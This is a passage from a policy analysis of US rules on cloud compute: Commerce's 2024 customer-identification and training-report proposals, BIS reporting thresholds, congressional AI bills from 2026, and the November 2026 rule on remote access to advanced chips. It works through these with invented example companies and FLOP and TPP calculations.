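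The two largest cloud companies also objected. AWS said the rule would be ineffective and could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). Microsoft wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024). NetChoice, another trade association, said the reporting could itself create security risks (NetChoice, 2024).

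Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies resell infrastructure. It assumed 25 affected firms for the low estimate and added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers for the high one, though it thought most of those resellers would not be affected.

Commerce's assumption about the number of accounts is a bigger problem. It assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checks, and that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. AWS opens accounts for anyone with an email address and a means of payment, so 1,000 is surely far too low for it. If a single large provider opened a million foreign accounts a year, checking them at $39 each would cost $39 million, more than half of the $71.5 million high estimate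 for the whole industry's checks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks especially burdensome for small businesses and wanted the government to revise or rescind Order 13984. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, joined other associations in asking Commerce to reconsider. Commerce had already rejected an exemption for small firms, arguing that hackers could use any exempt provider.

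### Would identity checks stop anyone?

CCIA expected hackers to get around the checks with stolen identities and disguised internet addresses. It cited a warning from a presidential advisory committee that the rules could expand the market for fraudulent identities. It also pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that needed no cloud account to hide its attacks because it sent them through hijacked routers and cameras. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supports the order's goal but also calls the proposed means ineffective.

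These are strong objections to checking every small account, but much weaker ones to checking a customer like Rowan. A customer renting 40,000 chips negotiates a contract and probably pays by bank transfer, so it couldn't simply sign up with a stolen credit card. A buyer could still set up a shell company, but a contract of that size would justify the provider spending days investigating it.

Several commenters preferred the draft's alternative, under which a provider with a good anti-abuse system could be exempted from the identification program. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), saw more potential in this alternative than in identity checks. It wanted Commerce to specify the minimum a system must contain and to give providers a fair process before withdrawing an exemption. CCIA and BSA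 similarly complained that the draft set no deadline for a decision, offered no appeal, and let Commerce revoke an exemption at any time.

The exemption would have weakened the proposal as a way to track compute. A provider could be excellent at detecting hackers without knowing who ultimately owned its largest AI customer. Exempt providers would still have had to report foreign training runs, but without the identity checks that would have made the names in those reports reliable.

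### Records, privacy and the Stored Communications Act

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raises concerns about collecting and disclosing users' information. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought that keeping foreign customers' data for two years was disproportionate to the risk and would make providers attractive targets for hackers. BSA wanted a limit of 90 days. Commerce had chosen two years so that investigators could still get the records if they later suspected an account.

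A 90-day retention period would often be too short for large training runs. A developer might finish training, close its account and release the model six months later. By the time anyone had reason to investigate the model, the provider could have deleted the identity records. Requiring a longer period only for the largest customers would avoid most of the harm to privacy.

The training report had a more serious legal problem. The Stored Communications Act protects customers' records at companies that offer storage or processing to the public, which includes most infrastructure providers. The Center for Democracy & Technology explains that the act bars these companies from giving the government a customer's name, address or payment details without at least a subpoena, but Commerce wanted providers to report those details automatically. The act has exceptions for emergencies and customer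 consent, but an emergency must involve an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the group did not think the consent exception applied.

BSA agreed, and thought some details of the training run might require a court order or a warrant. Commerce wrote that its proposal did not conflict with any federal rules, but did not discuss the act. This part of the proposal would have been very vulnerable in court, because an agency's general emergency powers do not normally override a specific law passed by Congress.

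The objection applies to sending the records to Commerce. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepts that requiring providers to collect and keep the records raises no problem under the act. It would therefore be much easier for the government to make Northgate find out who owns Rowan than to make Northgate report the answer.

BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own training runs to the government and that the provider only check that they have done so. This would probably avoid the conflict, and Northgate would still notice if Rowan rented enough chips to need a report and had not filed one. But nobody would compare Rowan's figures with Northgate's billing records, so Commerce would lose the main advantage of involving the provider.

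### What a provider could actually report

BSA thought well-targeted identity checks could help the government see who was developing the most capable models. Its main complaint about the training report was that Commerce had not clearly defined which training had to be reported. The Center for Democracy & Technology feared that providers might have to report any foreign customer training a large model, because almost any model that generates text or images "could be used" for disinformation. Commerce could have narrowed the requirement in later notices, but the draft set no limit on their scope.

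A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have solved most of that problem. BSA admitted that the threshold would miss powerful smaller models and might catch large rentals for purposes other than training, because providers could not tell what the chips were doing. The 2026 experiments on recognising training from power and chip readings make it look easier to exclude those rentals than it did in 2024.

BSA also complained that Commerce was asking for information that providers do not have, which is only partly right. Northgate knows which chips Rowan has and for how long, and could estimate the number of operations. But it does not know whether someone stole one of Rowan's earlier models three years ago, so it would have to ask Rowan, trust the answer, and then certify to Commerce that the report was "true, correct, and complete". Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average,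 which is hard to believe when the report covers four years of a customer's security breaches.

BSA also objected to the criminal penalties. A provider that wilfully broke the rule could be fined up to $1 million, and an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years. BSA thought the civil penalties were enough, at up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

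### After the revocation of Order 14110

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed when AGORA collected its text that March. In December 2026, US providers still had no general duty to verify their customers.

The revocation ended the instructions to require reports on foreign training runs and to make foreign resellers check identities. It did not affect Order 13984, which Trump had signed. *House Document 119-13*, a White House message to the Congress that convened in January 2025, still cites that order as part of the national emergency over cyberattacks.

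Commerce could therefore still use Order 13984 to require identity checks on foreign customers, with the same exemptions and powers to restrict accounts. It might also be able to keep some of the duties on resellers, because the order already covers foreign "sub-lessees", a term that seems to describe a reseller's customers.

The training report has a much weaker legal basis. Order 13984 covers identifying customers and keeping records, and Commerce attributed the report to Order 14110. A president could restore that order's instruction with a new order, but only Congress could change the Stored Communications Act.

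## The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on training runs and clusters

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that AI developers report their largest training runs to the government every quarter, and that owners of very large computing clusters report them too. Cloud providers would have reported their own machines but not the customers using them. Commerce's January 2024 proposal, by contrast, relied on providers to report their foreign customers' training runs.

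The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September, and the public had a month to comment. It would have carried out a part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 that applied to companies in the United States, whether or not they had foreign customers.

### A survey of the defence industry

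BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president act to ensure that US industry can support the country's defence. To study industry's capabilities, the president can require companies to file reports, keep records and open their books and premises to inspection. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.

BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needs to know how many US companies are developing such models or have the hardware to do so, whether the models are reliable, and whether their developers protect them from attack. Test results on whether a model helps people make biological weapons fit less easily into an industrial survey than a count of large clusters does, but BIS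 argued that the defence industry must prepare for enemies who also use these models.

This approach largely avoids the conflict with the Stored Communications Act that threatened the January proposal, because the developer would report on itself and the provider would report on its own hardware.

### The thresholds in chips

A developer would have to report a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster would meet the reporting threshold if its machines could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second and were connected by a network of 300 gigabits a second or faster, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The network condition excludes large collections of machines that exchange data too slowly to work closely together. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, but BIS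 planned to cover them in a separate survey, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

The number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on the numerical precision. At the chip's 8-bit peak speed, the threshold is

$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979\times10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500\ \text{H100s}.$$

At 16-bit precision, the number of H100s needed doubles to about 101,000. The lower figure of about 50,500 seems the more natural reading, since the test is what the cluster is capable of. A cluster of that size would need about 73 megawatts for its computing equipment, at the 1,453 watts per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply. About 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would be enough to meet the same test.

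A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full utilisation. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, it would take 29 days. If it could reach 10²⁰ only in 8-bit precision and the developer trained in 16-bit, it would take 58 days at 40% utilisation.

A cluster below the speed threshold can also cross the training threshold if it runs for long enough. Rowan's 40,000 H100s in the earlier example would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is above the training threshold, but their peak speed of 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second is below the speed threshold.

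Few companies could have met either threshold in 2024. Even the smallest qualifying cluster would have equalled about an eighth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's estimate based on power capacity.

### Notifications and follow-up questions

Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any qualifying activity in that quarter and any it planned for the following six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Under Order 14110, the answers from developers would cover:

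- current and planned training, and how the developer protects it from sabotage and theft
- who owns and holds the finished model's parameters, and how they are protected
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

Cluster owners would report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Executive Order 14110 applied this duty to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster. It is unclear whether renting a cluster counts as acquiring it. If it does, the provider and the customer would both have to report the same machines.

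The six-month look-ahead matters because a developer could otherwise start a 90-day run on 1 July and finish on 28 September, before the quarter ended and the run had to be reported. With the look-ahead, a developer that planned the run in spring would have to include it in its notification for April to June. A run both planned and started in July could still go unreported until autumn, but few companies can arrange tens of thousands of chips that quickly.

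A company that stopped meeting the thresholds would have to keep filing each quarter until it had affirmed seven times, over 21 months, that nothing had changed. Each report could be a simple notice. This requirement would give BIS a chance to notice a developer that fell below the thresholds for a year and then started another large run.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It promised to treat all of it as confidential under the Defense Production Act. The government would therefore have learned a great deal about the largest developers that the public could not see unless the developers published it.

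### The survey of January 2024

BIS already had some of this information from a mandatory survey. It had sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the kind of model that Order 14110 covered. The quarterly rule would have replaced this single survey with a continuing duty to report. Companies that had answered the survey in full would only have had to report changes.

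The survey went to companies that BIS already knew about. A general rule would also bind companies that BIS had never heard of, although BIS would still need a way to notice if they failed to report.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), collected in November 2024, lists the rule as not finalised. President Trump revoked Order 14110 two months later, and no final rule followed. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but not the power to collect them, which came from the Defense Production Act and Order 13603.

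### Two reports on the same training run

Alder, an invented US developer, rents 60,000 H100s from Northgate, the US provider in the earlier examples, and trains one model on them for 90 days. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the run takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The cluster's 8-bit peak is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so both companies would have to report to BIS.

The table compares their reports with one in which Northgate would report Alder as a customer. BIS did not propose this kind of report in September, though the January proposal would have required a similar one for foreign customers.

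| Fact | Alder's report on its training | Northgate's report on its cluster | A report by Northgate on Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of operations | Alder's own count | No | An estimate from chip-hours |
| Chips and time used | If BIS asks | Only the cluster's total capacity | Yes |
| Location of the chips | If BIS asks | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests and protection of the model | Yes | No | No |
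| Computing power from other providers | If Alder includes it | No | No |

Alder's report is the most informative, but BIS would have to trust Alder. Northgate's records are good evidence about a few simple facts.

An official with both sets of records could make a simple check. If *F* is the number of operations the developer reports, and provider *i* supplied *Nᵢ* chips for *Tᵢ* seconds, each with a peak speed of *Pᵢ*, then

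$$F \le \sum_i N_i \times T_i \times P_i.$$

Suppose Alder reports 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations and names Northgate as its only provider, but Northgate's bill shows only 10,000 H100s. Even at 8-bit precision, those chips could perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Either Alder's figure is wrong, or Alder used other chips it hasn't reported.

The check is weaker against a developer that reports too little. Suppose Alder rents all 60,000 chips but tells BIS it has no run above 10²⁶ operations. Northgate's records imply a ceiling of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision, so Alder's statement could be true if it kept the chips below 22% utilisation or used them for several smaller models. The records give BIS a very good reason to ask how Alder used the chips, but they don't prove that it lied.

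Comparing chip-hours would be more precise than comparing operations, because the provider already bills for them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers keep a database of everything they run, recording the chip type, chip-hours, user, model and kind of work. If Alder's database showed 80 million chip-hours at Northgate and the bill showed 130 million, BIS would know that 50 million were idle or missing from the database. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough against determined cheating, and argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Bills wouldn't reveal mislabelled hours, because Northgate's total would still match if Alder recorded training as customer service.

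Some developers publish part of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. A cloud bill could confirm the total amount of compute but not how the company allocated it.

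The September proposal would have given BIS a limited way to obtain Northgate's customer records. If Northgate reported a large cluster and no developer reported a matching training run, BIS could have used the Defense Production Act to subpoena the records. The Stored Communications Act makes an exception for subpoenas, at least for basic customer details, so a targeted demand would have been easier to defend legally than the automatic reports in the January proposal.

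This route depends on the owner reporting the cluster. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware. BIS could have used the registry to find clusters that owners had not reported. The registry would lead BIS to Northgate, but BIS would still have to ask Northgate about Alder.

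The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", so it would presumably have left out Rowan, a Singaporean company without a US presence. The January proposal would have covered Rowan's training run but not Alder's. BIS would have needed both rules to learn about large training runs by foreign and American customers, and it still would not have known about rentals below the thresholds.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

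The training threshold is based on the assumption that the most capable models take the most compute to train. That assumption now looks much weaker. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

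The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers, so the low figures don't come from leaving that stage out. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on this point and quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

Kaplan did not give a figure for each model, and "most" allows for some larger ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November, four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with about 10²⁷ operations. Both could be right if Sacks meant the very largest models. But an official who used 10²⁷ as the typical size of a frontier run would overestimate the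 compute used for most of Anthropic's releases by a factor of at least ten.

Outside estimates can be wrong about several things at once. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit precision, the work of roughly 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's article, he halved his estimate of the number of chips and guessed that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit precision, with a smaller model and less data per parameter. A developer's report would replace these guesses with a count, and a provider's bill would at least show the number of chips.

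Under the September proposal, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models individually. BIS would still have known that Anthropic's suppliers had very large clusters. Amazon's data centre in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly nine times the cluster threshold. As training methods improved, the cluster reports would have remained much more informative than the training reports.

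Anthropic, for example, probably had more than a million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, a million H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a 92-day quarter, enough for 31 separate runs at the threshold. A rule based on total compute use would catch a developer of that size, even though a rule based on individual runs could miss it.

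Lowering the training threshold would help for a while. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, compared with $140 million for 10²⁶. Sacks objected that a safety threshold of 10²⁵ could impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. That objection is reasonable for expensive audits but much less persuasive for a short quarterly form, which a company that spends $14 million on one training run can afford to fill in.

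Any fixed threshold will still become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient. A developer could then match the model with 10²⁶ operations, and after another improvement of the same size, with about 3.3 × 10²⁵. A threshold that covered the first model could therefore miss two later ones that were just as capable.

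BIS expected to update its thresholds as technology changed. To do that well, it would have needed to know how much compute recent models had used, including models just below the current threshold, which developers would not have had to report. BIS could have asked about those models in its follow-up questions, or required a much shorter report from every developer whose total compute was large.

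backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. That goes too far if the agreement watches the largest users, because Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Finding better training methods takes many experiments, which may well use more compute than the final run. The disclosure is worse news for anyone hoping to prevent a small, secret project from copying methods that others have already found.

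A regulator could use a model's abilities as the trigger instead. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic prefers a combination that includes tests of finished models, their ability to escape monitoring, and how far AI is developing its own successors. The case for testing abilities is strong because Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

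Nobody can test a model until its developer has trained it, but a contract for 60,000 chips exists months earlier. Compute is therefore still useful for deciding whom to question, even though it is a poor measure of which models are dangerous.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress put forward in 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Like the September 2024 proposal, they focus on developers, but they go well beyond collecting information.

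| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approving advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Setting safety standards, blocking release and limiting the pace of development |

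Hashim and colleagues describe nothing in the three bills that would require regular reports on compute or make cloud providers report on their customers. The government could still get some compute data through the bills' tests and approvals, but it would come from developers, not cloud providers.

The FRONTIER Act seems the least likely to do so. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises the original version, introduced in July. Its requirements depended on the developer's size and included documents describing each model, plans for managing risks, independent audits and reports of safety incidents. The summary doesn't list compute as something developers must report, though an auditor might ask how much compute a model used.

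Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then ask about training compute, and the developer would have a strong reason to answer. A company that trained a model only for its own use would not need this approval, so the regulator would not collect its compute data this way.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring compute data. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, limit the growth of models' capabilities or "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and CAISI couldn't enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each developer uses, and for what. CAISI's evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and public release, so they would be well placed to inspect records like those Dean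 and Larsen propose.

CAISI would also need to know whether a developer was using chips it had left out of those records. For rented chips, the best evidence would be the cloud provider's bill. If the draft gave CAISI no power over providers, the developer could supply the bill. But a developer trying to hide a rental would leave out that provider's bill, and CAISI would have to find the provider some other way.

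The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If Congress passed it in January 2027, a limit on compute would probably not apply until the middle of 2028.

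## The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips

The three proposals in Congress focus on companies that develop AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead focused on data centres abroad in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule it brought into force on 19 November 2026. The rule requires these data centres to find out which of their customers are Chinese, and it requires a licence when they use advanced US chips to supply Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. It doesn't ban Chinese companies from renting US chips or create a regular list of who rents them.

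The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) where other documents use "artificial intelligence", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. The term comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and does not change what the rule covers.

### Which chips and which customers

The rule extends an older restriction on sales. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. An exporter therefore needed a licence to ship H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan, but not to a Japanese company that planned to rent them to that subsidiary.

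Under the new control, the second shipment also needs a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre will use the chips to give a Chinese company direct or indirect access to a "significant" volume of computing power. The limit is 12 million TPP, the measure of chip capacity used in US export rules. Anyone who later moves the chips to another country, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence under the same conditions.

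China is the main target, but the control also covers companies from Macau and from every other country under a US arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Iran, North Korea and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Below, "covered customer" means a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in any of these places.

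This test suits large companies better than the one in Commerce's January 2024 proposal, because a Chinese group has a headquarters even if no individual owns 25% of it.

Rowan, the invented Singaporean company with a 30% Chinese investor, would not be a covered customer, because its headquarters is in Singapore and it has no Chinese parent. A data centre would still have to look into the investor, because BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places. A harder case would be a Chinese start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore on paper but kept its managers and engineers in Beijing.

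According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. US export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value comes from the United States. That exemption doesn't apply here, so a server built in Taiwan around covered US chips needs a licence on the same terms as the chips.

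### Knowledge and later changes of customer

An exporter needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. The term has the same meaning as in the January 2024 proposal, so deliberately avoiding finding out about the use is no defence.

Under the new rule, for example, the server maker Aivres would have needed a licence to sell Indosat the chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta, if Aivres knew they were for INF Tech. If Indosat had bought the machines for Indonesian customers and found INF Tech as a customer a year later, Aivres would have had nothing to disclose, and Indosat would have needed the licence.

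The second duty depends on an unusual legal definition. In US export rules, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without being moved. When a data centre abroad begins to supply covered customers above the threshold, its owner or operator has to get a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

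The phrase "direct or indirect" also prevents an operator from avoiding the rule by naming a reseller as its customer. If a foreign data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller, and the operator knows that a Chinese developer uses all of them, the operator is supplying the developer. Proving what the operator knew would be difficult.

### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold equals

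$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}830} \approx 758\ \text{H100s}.$$

A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has about 2.53 times the computing power of an H100, or about 40,050 TPP. The threshold is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{40{,}050} \approx 300\ \text{Blackwell chips}.$$

Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72. It takes five racks, with 14.4 million TPP, to exceed the threshold, since four have only 11.5 million. INF Tech's 32 racks have about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

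BIS says it chose a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model support this. DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 such chips provides about 18,200 chip-hours a day, so it could repeat that run in about five months.

The threshold is far below those in the two 2024 proposals. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ above which BIS proposed requiring developers to report. The new rule also doesn't require separating training from inference, because the threshold applies to the capacity available to a customer, whatever model the customer trains or runs on it.

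### One customer or all of them together

The rule's effect depends heavily on whether the 12 million TPP applies to each covered customer or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule supports both readings. In one passage, BIS is concerned about a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China, and in others about significant volumes for "companies".

Morrison Foerster's account fits the combined reading better. The firm describes the threshold as an aggregate for a data centre that serves "companies" from the listed places, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to those customers from what they provide to others. The word "aggregate" alone isn't conclusive, because it could also mean the total of one customer's chips.

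Suppose Northgate, the invented US provider, has a data centre in Japan with these customers:

| Customer | H100s rented | Covered customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese car maker | 400 | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese games company | 300 | Yes |
| Rowan | 1,000 | No |
| Small accounts that Northgate has not investigated | 100 | Unknown |

If the threshold applies to each customer, Northgate doesn't need a licence, because neither Chinese group has 758 H100s. If it applies to the total, Northgate already has 700 covered H100s and would cross the threshold if Chinese companies hold at least 58 of the 100 chips in the small accounts.

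Small customers would therefore matter under the combined reading, since ninety-five Chinese companies renting eight H100s each would be enough to require a licence. But Northgate wouldn't have to investigate every account. It could count every unchecked account as Chinese, and investigate only enough of them to keep the total below 758 H100s. A data centre with few Chinese customers could do this with fairly little work.

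The combined reading is safer for operators until BIS clarifies the point. It also better fits a control aimed at data centres, because the other reading would let an operator rent its whole building to Chinese companies as long as none rented more than 757 H100s.

### Linked data centres

The rule combines computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be purely digital. That description seems to fit much of the ordinary cloud business, where providers move work between sites according to demand.

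A Chinese developer could, however, rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and none of them would need a licence. The developer would have 7,000 H100s, more than nine times the threshold. Each operator would see only its own share, which is also why customers can hide large rentals from billing records.

Such a developer would struggle to train one large model on the scattered chips because data would move between them too slowly. It could still use them effectively to serve a finished model or to generate the many trial answers that reinforcement learning needs. The threshold therefore restricts single large clusters better than it restricts the total computing power available to a Chinese company.

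### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS exempts these systems on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

For this exception, an operator has to know what its customer is doing, as well as who the customer is and how many chips it has. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommendation businesses and also develops language models. Its planned cluster in Malaysia has about 36,000 Blackwell chips, 120 times the threshold. If exempt work doesn't count towards the total, ByteDance could use no more than about 300 of those chips, or 0.8% of the cluster, for other work without triggering the licence requirement.

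Current monitoring methods could hardly show that 99.2% of a cluster was doing exempt work. Even a 1% error rate would be too high. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether power or chip readings can distinguish a recommender system from a language model, and these systems can use similar designs and the same chips.

An operator would probably have to rely on a signed statement from ByteDance, perhaps with some inspection of its software. The operator could make the statement easier to check by running the recommender system on its own machines, disconnected from the rest. Otherwise, the exception could become the easiest way for a large Chinese internet company to keep renting chips.

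### Existing rentals and the February deadline

Many of these rentals were already running when the rule appeared. A data centre operator that was supplying covered customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date to continue. The licence must be granted, not just applied for, by 17 February 2027.

An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, which would lose access to new Nvidia chips, but a much weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

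BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline. An operator that asks whether the threshold applies to each customer or to the total may therefore have to apply for a licence before it gets an answer.

BIS will review licence applications case by case and hasn't committed to refusing them, so the effect on Chinese companies depends on how many it grants.

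### What operators must find out and what BIS receives

To comply, an operator must identify the headquarters and ultimate parent of any customer that could take it over the threshold, including customers behind a reseller. It must then convert the chips available to those customers into TPP and add up the total across linked sites. Its billing system doesn't do these things. The arithmetic is easy because TPP depends only on the type and number of chips, not on utilisation or numerical precision, which make FLOP estimates so uncertain.

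The operator also has to keep the total up to date, because a customer may add chips or a Chinese group may buy an independent customer. Customers who rent by the hour can rise above the threshold for one afternoon, so a cautious operator would set a limit in the software that allocates machines.

The government receives much less of this information. The rule's summary mentions a reporting requirement only for shipments to US companies in five countries. Under the remote access control, BIS learns about a rental mainly when somebody applies for a licence.

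| Fact about a rental abroad | What the operator must find out | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Who is renting | Headquarters, ultimate parent and any Chinese control | Covered customers, if the operator applies for a licence |
| How much they rent | Capacity in TPP, across linked data centres | The capacity in the application |
| What they use it for | Whether the work is a commercial recommender system, if the operator relies on that exception | The intended use stated in the application |
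| Covered rentals below the threshold | Enough to know the total is below 12 million TPP | Nothing automatically |
| Rentals by companies from other countries | Enough to know that they are not covered | Nothing automatically |

An operator that stays at 11.9 million TPP, or decides that all its Chinese customers' work is exempt, therefore needs to know a lot but does not have to report any of it unprompted, though BIS could ask for its records in an investigation. Export rules generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, longer than the two years in the January 2024 proposal.

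The public will learn even less, because US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential. If Oracle applies for a licence for ByteDance's cluster in Johor, BIS will have an official figure for the cluster's size, but ChinaTalk will still have to estimate it.

### Shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the approved recipient. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

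Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as the party shipping or transferring the chips meets certain reporting requirements. For example, a server maker that ships 10,000 chips to Oracle in Johor has to report, but if Oracle ships its own servers there, Oracle does.

These reports should help BIS better estimate how many chips US cloud providers have in the five countries. But a server maker may well not know who rents the chips after delivery, so its reports are a poor way to identify end users.

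The exemption covers only the licence for the destination. A US company still needs a licence if it will supply covered customers above the threshold. The table shows how both requirements would apply to the rentals discussed earlier if the operator ordered new chips today for the same customer.

| Rental | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Indosat to INF Tech, Indonesia (2,304 chips) | Yes | Yes, at about 8 times the threshold |
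| Aolani to ByteDance, Malaysia (36,000 chips) | Yes | Yes, unless the work is exempt |
| Oracle to ByteDance, Malaysia | No, if the shipper reports | Yes, unless the work is exempt |
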